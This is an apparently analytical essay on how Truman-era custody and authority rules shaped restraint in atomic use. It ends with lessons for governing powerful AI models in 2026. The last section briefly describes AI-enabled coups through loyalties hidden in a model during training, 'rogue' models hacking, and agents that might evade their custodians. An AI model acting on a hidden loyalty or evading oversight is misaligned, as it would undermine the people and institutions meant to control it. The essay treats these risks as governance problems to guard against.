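| Truman's aversion | He refuses even with bombs available and a war going badly | Fits, but nobody asked him to order an attack | Mostly fits, though he ordered plans for an atomic attack |
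| A norm against use | Officials fear the judgment of the public and allies | Officials feared a moral debate | Strong among allies, weak among Americans |
| Few bombs and doubt about results | Use becomes likelier as the stockpile grows | Fits | The stockpile grew, but no use followed |
| Soviet armies | The United States avoids attacks that could start a war in Europe | Fits | Fits |
| No war that called for the bomb | No use without a desperate military crisis | Fits | Fits only if the retreats of 1950 were not desperate enough |
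| Civilian custody | Use becomes likelier as the military gains custody | Fits | The military gained nine bombs, but no use followed |

### Berlin, 1948

All six explanations fit 1948, so the Berlin crisis is not evidence for one over another. No American forces were fighting, and the country had few bombs and very few people who could assemble them. The B-29s that flew to Europe that summer could not carry atomic bombs. Dingman (1988), in *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War*, notes that they resembled the aircraft that had dropped the bombs in 1945 but had not been modified to carry them.

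The claim that civilian custody prevented an unauthorized attack in 1948 has very little support. If Truman had agreed to Forrestal's request that July and given the armed forces the whole stockpile, an officer who wanted to attack without orders would still have needed an assembly team for at least a day, a modified bomber and a willing crew. These obstacles would have stopped him more reliably than the Commission's few custodians, who depended on military guards. There is also no sign that any officer wanted to launch such an attack.

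The evidence better supports the claim that the rules only recorded Truman's preference, at least for the power to order an attack. Wellerstein suggests that Truman left the rules for use unwritten until 1948 because he did not want to think about using the weapon again. NSC-30 then confirmed what he was already doing.

Custody was different, because Congress had written civilian custody into the Act before the dispute with Forrestal began. To refuse the military in 1948, Truman only had to leave the bombs where they were. If the May-Johnson bill had passed and a general had been running the programme, Truman would have had to take the bombs away from the military during the Berlin blockade, against the advice of the Joint Chiefs. He might have done it, but it would have been much harder than refusing a transfer.

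Even without dropping the bomb again, Washington used it as a threat. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum over Iran in 1946, though historians have found no record of one. The flight of the B-29s in 1948 was widely understood as a warning. According to Dingman, American leaders doubted at the time that the bombers had helped settle the Berlin crisis. They later remembered the flight as a success and tried to repeat it.

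### Korea, 1950 to 1953

Korea is a better test because the United States was at war, its troops were twice in serious retreat, its stockpile was growing fast, and the military received complete bombs during the war.

Truman considered atomic weapons from the first day of the Korean War. On 25 June 1950 he asked General Vandenberg whether American aircraft could destroy Soviet bases near Korea. Vandenberg said they could, but only with atomic bombs. According to Dingman, Truman then ordered plans for an atomic attack in case the Soviet Union entered the war, and nobody in the room objected. Truman's aversion to the bomb evidently did not rule out using it in a war with the Soviet Union.

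Two weeks later American troops were falling back, and the Joint Chiefs considered a suggestion from their chairman, General Omar Bradley, to put atomic weapons at MacArthur's disposal. They set it aside on 9 July. Dingman gives three reasons: they doubted MacArthur's judgment, they did not want Korea to disrupt plans for the defence of Europe, and they hesitated to use atomic weapons where the result was unlikely to be decisive. MacArthur was interested, and in mid-July he told two visiting service chiefs that he could use the bomb to block the routes into Korea from the north.

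This is the closest thing in the record to an attack that civilian custody might have prevented. MacArthur, as field commander, saw a use for the bomb, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had thought of supplying him, and the Pentagon had no complete bombs to send. But the Joint Chiefs turned the idea down for military reasons that would have applied even if they, rather than the Commission, had held the bombs. MacArthur made his suggestion to his superiors and did not claim a right to act on it.

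The events of August are better evidence that custody made an atomic attack harder to launch. PBS reports that on 1 August the government decided to send ten B-29s to Guam with unarmed atomic bombs. One crashed on take-off in California four days later, killing a dozen people, and the others waited on Guam. Because the Commission kept the cores in the United States, Truman could move most of an atomic strike force to the Pacific without giving anyone there the means to begin an atomic attack. This made it much harder for a commander to launch one alone, but only slightly harder for the president to order one.

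In April 1951 Truman removed even that obstacle for nine bombs. Ross reports that Wellerstein sees the transfer as half of an unspoken political bargain. Truman was about to dismiss the very popular MacArthur, which would show that the military answered to civilians, and he gave the Joint Chiefs custody of some bombs to show his confidence in the military. An unspoken bargain would leave little written evidence, so this remains an inference, but the two decisions came within a week of each other, which supports it. If Wellerstein is right, Truman gave up custody of a few bombs to protect his authority to decide whether the bomb was used.

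The Air Force had nine bombs on Guam for the last two years of the Korean War and did not use them. These were only about 2 per cent of the stockpile, but one bomb would have been enough for an unauthorized attack. The power to order an attack stayed with the president throughout, and officers respected it even though the Commission did not hold the bombs. This is the best evidence that civilian custody was not necessary for restraint, though it comes from a period when Truman had just dismissed General MacArthur for disobedience.

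A shortage of bombs does not explain American restraint in Korea very well either. The stockpile grew several times over between 1949 and 1952, and by Dingman's count the Air Force had more than 260 aircraft that could deliver atomic bombs when the war began. The Joint Chiefs still wanted to save bombs for Europe, so scarcity may have mattered in the first summer of the war, but by 1952 the country could have spared a few. Doubts about the bomb's effectiveness lasted longer, because the North Korean and Chinese armies offered few suitable targets.

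The evidence for a norm against using the bomb is mixed. Truman's remarks at his November 1950 press conference alarmed people around the world and brought Attlee to Washington, so American leaders knew that an atomic attack would damage their alliances. But the American public was much less troubled; according to Small Wars Journal's *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War*, in November 1951 a majority supported using the bomb in Korea, and non-use was far from inevitable. This fits Tannenwald's view that the taboo was only beginning to form. Truman's refusals to use the bomb also helped create the taboo, so it is hard to separate the norm from his own aversion as causes of restraint in these years.

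Truman's reluctance to use the bomb and his fear of a wider war that would leave Europe exposed both fit the record of the Korean War fairly well. He had both motives, and nothing in that record separates their effects. The front also stabilized each time before he had to decide whether to use atomic weapons in a desperate situation. In July 1950, staff officers at the Pentagon and the commander of the Pacific fleet had predicted that Congress and the public would demand their use in that case. The perimeter in the south held that summer, and United Nations forces stopped the Chinese advance in early 1951.

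### The advocates of preventive war

During its atomic monopoly, the United States could attack the Soviet Union without risking an atomic bomb in return, which it would not be able to do again. Some officers and officials thought it should attack then, or at least while the Soviet arsenal was small. If the institutions prevented anything, it was plausibly an attack of this kind.

Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, argues that the idea of preventive war followed naturally from the theory of strategic bombing, which held that no defence could stop every bomber in the air, so the safest course was to destroy the enemy's bombers and factories first. In December 1947 the board that had evaluated the Bikini tests wrote, in the report that Truman later declined to release, that the United States must be ready to take offensive measures "before a potential enemy can inflict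 significant damage upon us".

The Joint Chiefs put brackets around the paragraphs on striking first when they sent the report to the White House. In a covering letter, they called the change a political decision for the commander in chief. Forrestal attached his own letter about legislation that would require the president, after consulting the cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. Neither the Joint Chiefs nor Forrestal argued against the idea in these letters, as Gentile points out, but neither claimed that the military could act on it on its own authority.

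Gentile uses "preventive war" for any attack on an enemy who seems to threaten the country. This covers both preventive attacks, which destroy a rival who may become dangerous in a few years, and pre-emptive attacks, which hit an enemy who is about to strike. Much of what Gentile quotes concerns an enemy preparing to attack, so it is better evidence of support for pre-emption. Preventive war in the strict sense did have support, but that support was narrower than his article suggests.

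The government's fullest answer came in *NSC 68* (1950), a long National Security Council policy review that Truman had ordered on the same day he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. *NSC 68* considered war as one of four possible courses and rejected it. On the military side, it predicted that an atomic attack would not make the Kremlin surrender and that the Soviet army could still dominate most or all of Eurasia. Harmon's officers had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier.

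NSC 68 also argued on moral grounds that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and that "the shock of responsibility for a surprise attack would be morally corrosive". People in other countries, above all in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just, so victory would not produce a stable peace. The report noted that the United States was not prepared to threaten to use its atomic superiority to force an agreement on the Soviet Union.

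NSC 68 ruled out starting a war for the sake of a temporary advantage, but it accepted a pre-emptive attack in answer to a blow that was "on its way or about to be delivered". It also rejected a promise never to use atomic weapons first, on the grounds that the Soviet Union would take it as a sign of weakness and allies would think that Washington meant to abandon them. The United States therefore kept the option of using the bomb first in a war that another country had started.

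#### Matthews and Anderson

The argument became public in the first summer of the Korean War. On 25 August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, spoke at the Boston naval shipyard before an audience that TIME put at 100,000. He called on Americans to become "aggressors for peace" and said they should be willing to pay any price for it, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace".

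The administration disowned the speech within two days. In a broadcast on 1 September, transcribed by the Truman Library, Truman said, "We do not believe in aggressive or preventive war", and called such war the weapon of dictators. He later wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing except peace. Gentile warns that Truman's memory made policy in the 1940s look more like later deterrence than it was, but the broadcast, given a week after the speech, does not depend on his memory.

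Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College in Alabama, gave a newspaper interview at about the same time. For years he had lectured officers privately, for three or four hours at a stretch, on the case for an atomic attack on the Soviet Union. He told the reporter that he did not advocate preventive war but "the shedding of illusions". Then he said, "Give me the order to do it", and promised to destroy five Soviet atomic bases in a week. He later admitted that he had made up the number. General Vandenberg suspended him from his command and ordered an investigation.

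Anderson lost his post, but Matthews remained Secretary of the Navy until 1951 and then became ambassador to Ireland, according to the Truman Library's *Matthews, Francis P. Papers*. TIME observed that Anderson had said publicly what many officers said in private. His superiors had tolerated his lectures and acted only when a newspaper printed his views, so they were punishing the publicity more than the opinion. Still, even Anderson, the most outspoken uniformed advocate of an attack, was asking for an order and did not suggest that the Air Force could act without one.

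Many members of the public agreed with Matthews. One New Yorker, Edwin Hopkins, sent him the words of a marching song he had written in favour of preventive war. The historical research note *What Are We Waiting For*, which takes its title from the song, finds that many supporters had no idea how many bombs the country had or how hard they were to deliver. Official secrecy about the stockpile was partly responsible, because it let the public imagine an arsenal that could win a war in days. This made preventive war easier to advocate.

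The idea returned inside the government in January 1951, when the war in Korea was going badly. Stuart Symington, who had been Secretary of the Air Force during the custody dispute and now ran the National Security Resources Board, which planned for mobilization, proposed a policy in a paper called NSC-100. Funigiello (1990), in *Managing Armageddon*, describes the paper as a nuclear ultimatum to the Soviet Union combined with a plan for preventive war against China. The administration rejected the proposal outright.

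The Atomic Energy Commission's custody played no visible part in any of these decisions. Truman and his advisers rejected preventive war because they thought it was wrong and would not work. Presidential control helped in a more limited way, because Anderson, Matthews and Symington could only try to persuade the president, who could ignore them.

### Always and never

In testimony to a Senate committee, *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) described an "always/never dilemma" that explains why the dispute over custody was so hard to settle. Deterrence requires weapons that always work when the president orders their use, even after a devastating attack, while safety requires that they never explode by accident or without a valid order. Measures that serve one requirement often make the other harder to meet. For example, if commanders have permission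 in advance to use nuclear weapons, an enemy cannot prevent retaliation by killing the president, but a confused officer is more likely to start a nuclear war.

Feaver had covered the subject at length in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a history of civilian control. Scott Sagan, another scholar of nuclear safety, drew a bleaker conclusion from the dilemma, writing that political leaders had asked the military "to do the impossible" (quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*).

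Forrestal and Truman were arguing about this dilemma in 1948, though they had no name for it. Forrestal feared that the weapons would not be ready in time, and Truman feared that a dashing lieutenant-colonel would use one. Truman's position was easier to defend during the American monopoly, when a slower response carried limited risk because no enemy could destroy the stockpile in a surprise atomic attack. The Soviet test of 1949 increased that risk, and on Feaver's account one would expect a shift towards military custody. The account explains changes in custody better than it explains non-use, because it concerns how to keep a weapon both ready and under control, with little on when a president will want to use it.

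Feaver also distinguishes three kinds of safeguard: "hardware", the technical devices on a weapon; "software", the rules and procedures; and "wetware", the people who follow them. Keeping the core apart from the rest of the bomb was a crude hardware safeguard. When Truman gave the Air Force nine complete bombs, he relied on rules and obedience instead. Permissive action links, electronic locks that make a weapon useless without a code, came later.

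Feaver thinks that people matter most and that technical restrictions can backfire. If senior officials impose controls that stop their subordinates from doing their jobs, the subordinates find ways around the controls, and the officials may not know about it. This "paradox of control" partly supports Truman's caution in 1951 and 1952, when he met some of the military's demands and kept his own authority clear. A total refusal during a war might have tempted the services to evade it.

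The word "never" here covers only accidents and unauthorized attacks. If a president gives a valid order for a foolish or unjust attack and the bombs fall on time, the system of control has worked as its designers intended. Feaver recognizes this problem and asks whether a president would understand the options, whether advisers would reach him in time, and whether officers would recognize an illegal order and refuse it. These questions concern people's judgment, and none of the arrangements of Truman's time guaranteed good answers to them.

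### The objection to one person's decision

Two critics have argued that presidential control weakened a more important restraint, the Constitution's division of the power to make war. The historian Garry Wills, in *Bomb Power* (2010), traces the modern presidency to the Manhattan Project. Roosevelt's government built the bomb in secret with money that few members of Congress knew about. Wills argues that later presidents used their sole control of the weapon to justify secrecy and military action without Congress in many other matters.

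Elaine Scarry, a professor of literature, goes further in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). She argues that under the Constitution, Congress must declare war and the population must agree to carry it out before the country fights. She connects the population's consent with the Second Amendment right to bear arms. Because a president needs only a few crews to use nuclear weapons, rather than a large army that has to be persuaded to fight, Scarry thinks the weapons are incompatible with constitutional democracy.

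In 1949 the constitutional scholar Clinton Rossiter asked, "How shall we be governed in an atomic war?" (quoted in Funigiello). Rossiter thought that an emergency would require what he called constitutional dictatorship, and he proposed safeguards such as clear lines of command and a congressional committee that could recommend an end to martial law. Another of his safeguards was to choose presidents of the highest intellect and character, which is good advice but does not limit a president's power. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1950) noted that some enthusiasts for air power wanted to broaden the president's constitutional power so that he could order a surprise atomic attack, so they evidently assumed that he did not yet have that power.

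Defenders of presidential control usually reply that Congress would have no time to vote, which is a serious argument for the age of missiles but a weak one for the years of the American atomic monopoly. In 1948 an atomic attack on the United States still seemed years away, so Congress had time to require its own consent for the first use of the bomb. A Soviet invasion of Europe would have called for speed, but the atomic offensive would have taken weeks to carry out. Wills and Scarry therefore have their strongest case in the years when Truman set the precedent.

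A better reply is that Truman was more reluctant to use the bomb than many of the people with whom he might have shared the decision. Officers expected Congress and the public to demand its use if things went badly in Korea, and in late 1951 most Americans supported using it there. The risk could have been greater if Congress alone had held the power, but Wills and Scarry do not need to argue for that arrangement. A rule requiring the consent of both the president and Congress would have let either of them stop an attack, so Truman could still have refused as he did. Requiring Congress's consent could have made a first strike less likely under a different president, but it would have caused delay and perhaps weakened deterrence if the Soviet Union expected Congress to hesitate.

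Feaver warns that reforms that leave the arsenal unusable in a crisis might tempt an enemy and make nuclear war more likely. He adds that the line between the war powers of Congress and the president has never been entirely clear, so any law that limits the president is open to challenge. He recommends caution but accepts that proposals to consult Congress or to require other cabinet members to certify an order deserve study. His argument is reasonable for a country that faces nuclear-armed enemies but much less persuasive for one with a nuclear monopoly.

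Concentrating power in the president also has some merit as a way to control the military. *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes presidential authority as the solution to civilian control of nuclear weapons, but a precarious one, because presidents may make concessions to military expertise. Truman had kept the right to refuse to use the bomb, but the services' war plans gave him very few alternatives if he did.

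### A president eager to use the bomb

If the president in December 1950, when the Chinese army was driving south, had been someone who agreed with Matthews, all the rules of Truman's time would still have been in force.

To use the bomb, Truman would have needed complete weapons near the fighting. He could order the Atomic Energy Commission to deliver them, and the commissioners could only protest or resign. NSC-30 left the timing of the decision to him, so he could make it the same day. The special committee of the National Security Council could advise him. Britain could object to the use of its bases, but bombers could operate from Guam. Congress could cut off money or begin to impeach him, but either would have taken longer than the attack.

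Anderson had asked only for an order, and the president would have given one. Officers could have refused an illegal order, but no statute made this one clearly illegal. Some might have argued that only Congress could authorize a wider war with China, but the president's lawyers would have answered that he was commander in chief and that American troops were already fighting the Chinese army in Korea.

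The real obstacles would have been practical. The Joint Chiefs would probably have repeated their doubts about wasting bombs on Korea and weakening the defence of Europe. Crews would have had to fly out the cores and find targets worth attacking. These obstacles might well have dissuaded a president who was merely impatient, but they would not have stopped one who was determined to use the bomb. Those caused by scarcity shrank every year as the factories made more bombs.

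Some of the rules would even have helped a president who wanted to attack. Secrecy would have kept the plan from the public and most of Congress until it was too late to object. The authority Vandenberg used to remove a general who called for an attack would also have allowed him to remove a general who opposed one. The president's wishes carried great weight in these institutions, and Truman happened to want restraint.

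Dwight Eisenhower's presidency comes closest to testing whether the institutions restrained American use of the bomb. He was more willing than Truman to think of the bomb as a weapon, though he was not eager for an atomic war. The minutes of a National Security Council meeting on 11 February 1953 record him suggesting that the government consider using tactical atomic weapons against the area around Kaesong, in Korea. His Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wanted to break down what he called the false distinction between atomic weapons and others. The Commission still held nearly all the country's complete bombs, but this did not limit Eisenhower's choices, as his order of June 1953 showed.

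Eisenhower had not used the bomb by the time of the armistice on 27 July 1953. Dulles later claimed that an atomic threat had ended the war. Dingman calls this claim "doubly deceptive", partly because it drew attention away from what Truman's government had done with the same weapons. Eisenhower's restraint suggests that non-use did not depend on Truman's feelings alone, but the evidence is limited because he had been in office for only six months and the peace talks were making progress. If the talks had failed, he could have ordered an atomic attack without anyone else's consent.

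## What the case suggests for governing decisive AI capabilities

A decisive AI capability is one that could give its holder a lasting military or political advantage, for example by disabling a rival's power grids and communications faster than the rival could repair them. Nobody has shown that any 2026 model has such a capability. People had similar doubts about the bomb. Harmon's officers did not expect it to win a war by itself, but Congress still had to decide who would keep it.

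The closest thing to a test so far is the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic that can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Officials and company executives spent much of 2026 arguing over who could use it and its successors.

### Who owns, holds, uses and inspects the strongest models

In July 1945 the Army alone had every kind of control over the bomb. In 2026 private companies own and hold the strongest AI models. They hold each model as a set of weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and that a computer needs to run it. Customers usually don't receive the weights. They send requests over the internet to computers that the company owns or rents, and no official approves each request.

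In April Anthropic kept Mythos from the public because hackers might exploit it. The company shared a version with selected organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, so that they could secure their software, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). About 50 organisations had access, including the US National Security Agency. Anthropic wanted to add about 70 more, but the White House objected. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, it objected because of the security risk and because it feared that more users would leave the government with less computing capacity. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied capacity was a constraint.

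On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary cooperation with AI companies. Nothing in the order was to be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under the export-control laws, which govern the sale of sensitive goods and know-how abroad. The company needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use Mythos 5 or a related model, Fable 5. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

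Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the legal theory behind the letter novel. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of software as outside export controls, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend the controls to such use. In November 1950, Truman's White House made a similarly doubtful legal claim about who could authorize use of the bomb.

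The department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction on 26 June, and it lifted the controls on both models about three weeks after imposing them, according to DW. Also on 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a broad release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the president had taken control of model releases without authority from Congress. The Center, a liberal research group critical of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

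Anthropic's position is close to this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute. It says officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the model's safeguards.

Inspection depends mostly on agreements. Anthropic says that its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch. None of them found a way to bypass the safeguards very broadly, though the company expected that someone eventually would.

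Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX also signed an accord with Trump in September. Each promised to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and to hire an outside auditor to do the same, by 31 December. Stan (2026) reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews (*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), and companies face no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026).

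| | The bomb, 1948 | The strongest American models, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Atomic Energy Commission | The company that trained the model |
| Holder | The Commission, with military guards | The company, on computers it owns or rents |
| Who may order its use | The president | The company and its customers, within the law and the company's terms |
| Who can inspect it | The Military Liaison Committee and the Joint Committee, by statute | Evaluators and auditors, by agreement with the company |

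Congress required the Commission to keep the Joint Committee informed, and it has placed no comparable duty on AI companies. Several senators have written to the administration to ask about its framework for new models. The Center for American Progress describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of the problems. A narrower bill, the ATOMIC Act, would have the national laboratories of the Energy Department, the Atomic Energy Commission's successor, test advanced models for nuclear risks (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, 2026). Those laboratories include Los Alamos. OpenAI itself wants more than promises, and its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls for "durable institutions" and decisions made through representative government.

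### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The year's main dispute over military use of AI began with a contract under which Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the armed forces but prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept that language, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

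Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth wrote that American forces would "never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud*, 2026). Emails that a court later released show that the two sides disagreed about these limits, not about whether the military could have the models at all (Constantin, *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*, 2026). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) uses contract records to show that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all had close military ties.

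Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. She observed that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which did not fit "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important military operations (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably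 agree.

The majority's worry resembles Forrestal's in 1948, when he argued against relying on another agency for a weapon. Anthropic argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, much as Bradbury argued in 1947 that the bombs were too temperamental for soldiers to keep. Bradbury's argument weakened as bombs and training improved, and Anthropic's will weaken too if models become more reliable. Anthropic's objection to domestic surveillance rests on rights, so better technology would not weaken it.

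The comparison with the Commission also favours the Pentagon in one respect, because the Commission never claimed a say in what the bomb was for. Gordon Dean asked only to advise and disclaimed any vote on targets. Anthropic, whose executives were neither elected nor confirmed by the Senate, tried to forbid whole classes of military use. The Chicago and Oak Ridge petitioners of 1945 feared a commission that answered to nobody, and a citizen could have the same fear of a company that sets terms for the military.

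But "any lawful use" restrains the armed forces only as far as the law does, and Congress wrote most of that law before such AI models existed. If Congress had passed clear rules on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance, the Pentagon could have cited them, and a company would have had less reason to write its own. Without such rules, the choice in February was between one official's judgment and one company's.

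### Using the atomic precedent

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four areas: the early governance of a new technology, international strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. None of these areas concerns which part of a government should hold a dangerous capability and which part should use it, so the custody dispute has received little attention in this literature. One partial exception in the review is a study of nuclear safety cooperation that considers "Permissive Action Links for AI", named after the electronic locks on later American weapons.

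Supporters of the comparison point to the scale of the danger and to the institutions that dealt with it. *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age*, an article in The National Interest (2025), uses the atomic age to argue for clear federal rules on AI. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, thinks the analogy with fission "breaks down rather quickly", as does the simple Manhattan Project model, but he still sees a use for the institutions descended from that project.

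Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, object that a nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Their objection is strong for ordinary AI, which has uses as varied as translation and tax forms. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, takes a better approach by setting conditions. Nuclear-style governance may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that someone can monitor. A decisive capability would meet the first condition by definition. Whether it met the others would depend on how cheaply people could copy and run it.

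Some proposals for AI are modelled on the atomic programme. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI with human-level abilities. A state-led project could guard its model weights more closely than competing companies do, and it would answer to elected officials. Secrecy might still fail, however. Hatz cites a study by Toby Ord, who concluded from Soviet spying that key ideas would leak even under security as tight as that of Los Alamos.

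The more serious objection is that such a project could help a small group seize power at home. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar and published by the research organisation Forethought, describes how advanced AI could make this possible. Leaders could deploy systems loyal only to themselves, someone could hide a loyalty in a model during training, or a few people could have exclusive access to AI abilities such as hacking or military planning. Past coups needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, but AI could do much of their work.

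A single state project would make exclusive access more likely, because one organisation would own, hold and use the strongest model, as the Army did with the bomb in July 1945. Leaving development to companies spreads power among several holders, but it also creates more places from which someone could steal the weights. The atomic record is not enough to determine which danger is greater, since the United States never had competing private owners of bombs.

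### How a model differs from a bomb

Atomic bombs were scarce and could be counted, so an inspector could have noticed if one had gone missing. Model weights are a file that a thief can copy while leaving the original in place, and no inspection of the original would reveal the theft. Soviet spies stole bomb designs, but the Soviet government still had to build reactors and make plutonium, and it didn't test its first bomb until 1949. A government that stole a finished model would need only enough computers to run it. Hatz notes that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel.

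Truman could keep atomic bombs in storage without harming the economy because civilians had no use for them, but people use AI models all day. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, it withdrew what it described as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A model's ability to find flaws in software also helps both attackers and defenders, so a government that withholds the model takes a defensive tool from some of the people it wants to protect.

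After 10 August 1945, nobody was to drop another atomic bomb without the president's express authority. No one could separately authorize each use of an AI model that answers requests around the clock. Officials and companies decide which uses to allow earlier, when they release a model, sign a contract or set its terms. A contract for "any lawful use" therefore resembles Handy's standing order of July 1945 more than Truman's rule. An official could still require a separate order for a few grave acts, such as a cyberattack on a foreign power grid. That requirement would work only if someone could tell when a series of small requests added up to such an act.

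Finally, a bomb did nothing until a crew armed and dropped it, but models working as agents take many steps without a person directing each one, some of them unwelcome. The Center for American Progress refers to numerous recently disclosed incidents of hacking by "rogue" models. The 1948 custody system divided power among people and agencies and made no provision for a weapon that might evade its custodian.

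| Property | Atomic bomb, 1945 to 1949 | AI model, 2026 | Consequence for custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Needs reactors or enrichment plants | Needs a copy of the weights | Counting and guarding the original is not enough |
| Civilian use | None | Constant | Withdrawal harms ordinary users and defenders |
| Orders | One for each attack, from August 1945 | General permission covering many uses | Limits must come before release or in contracts |
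| Unintended action | Accidents | Accidents, and hacking by rogue models | Someone must watch the model as well as its users |

### Separating the holder from the user

The Commission had bombs but no way to deliver them, and the Air Force, which had the bombers, had no complete bombs until 1951. An AI company that provides a model by remote access is in a similar position, and in some ways a stronger one. The Commission lost control of a bomb once the military had it, but a company can let the military use a model for months without handing over the weights, and can cut off access at any time. Events in June showed how quickly access can end.

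The power to stop also alarmed the appeals court. A military that builds its plans around a model needs to know that the model will work, which is the "always" half of Feaver's dilemma. The Commission and the armed forces eased the same problem in 1948 by rehearsing the transfer of weapons. A contract for AI could similarly guarantee service for agreed uses, require regular exercises, and include a short list of uses that the company may refuse. If the military insists on running the model on its own computers, the company will be in much the same position as the eleven civilians at Site Baker, who supervised weapons that soldiers guarded and maintained.

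The comparison also fails on a more basic point, because an AI company can use what it holds. Lilienthal had custody of the bombs but could not have attacked anyone with them. Anthropic and OpenAI can put their strongest models to work for themselves before any customer sees them, which is one form of the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. Separating the army from the company does not address this. Within the company, different people would have to control the weights and direct the model's most dangerous uses, and outsiders would need to see records of both. The outside auditors promised under the September accord could be a start, if the companies let them see those records.

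A public agency could take custody of decisive AI capabilities, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with the bombs in 1947. The Atomic Energy Act gave custody to five commissioners but let the president order them to hand the bombs over. An AI commission built the same way would protect the country from a reckless general or company executive, but a reckless president could command it along with the other agencies.

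### One person's restraint

Truman's institutions mostly followed his wishes, and they would have given far less protection against a president who wanted to use the bomb. The Center for American Progress raises the same concern about AI, arguing that without public rules, an administration could secretly name its own party's national committee a "trusted partner" and refuse the other party early access before an election. The example is hypothetical, but officials used similar power in June and July, when they decided which organisations could use two companies' newest models.

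Courts already act as a restraint on AI policy, though they played no part in Truman's custody dispute with Forrestal. Judge Lin ruled against a sitting president within six months of the formal designation. Courts are slow, however, and in the AI case they disagreed with one another. They can decide who may sell to the Pentagon, but they could do little during an attack that lasted an afternoon.

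The delay caused by requiring a second person's consent would do less harm for AI releases than for missile launches. A government usually has days or weeks to consider whether a new model is safe to release, so a judge or a committee of Congress could confirm an emergency restriction soon after the president imposed it. Congress had similar time during the atomic monopoly but did not require its own consent to a first atomic attack. The objection to delay would be much stronger for an urgent cyberattack in response to another.

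Relying on a company's conscience has the same weakness. Amodei's refusal in February kept Anthropic's models from two uses, on terms the company set. According to the Center, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic. Truman's refusal was enough because only he could order an American atomic attack, whereas a customer refused by one company can find another supplier.

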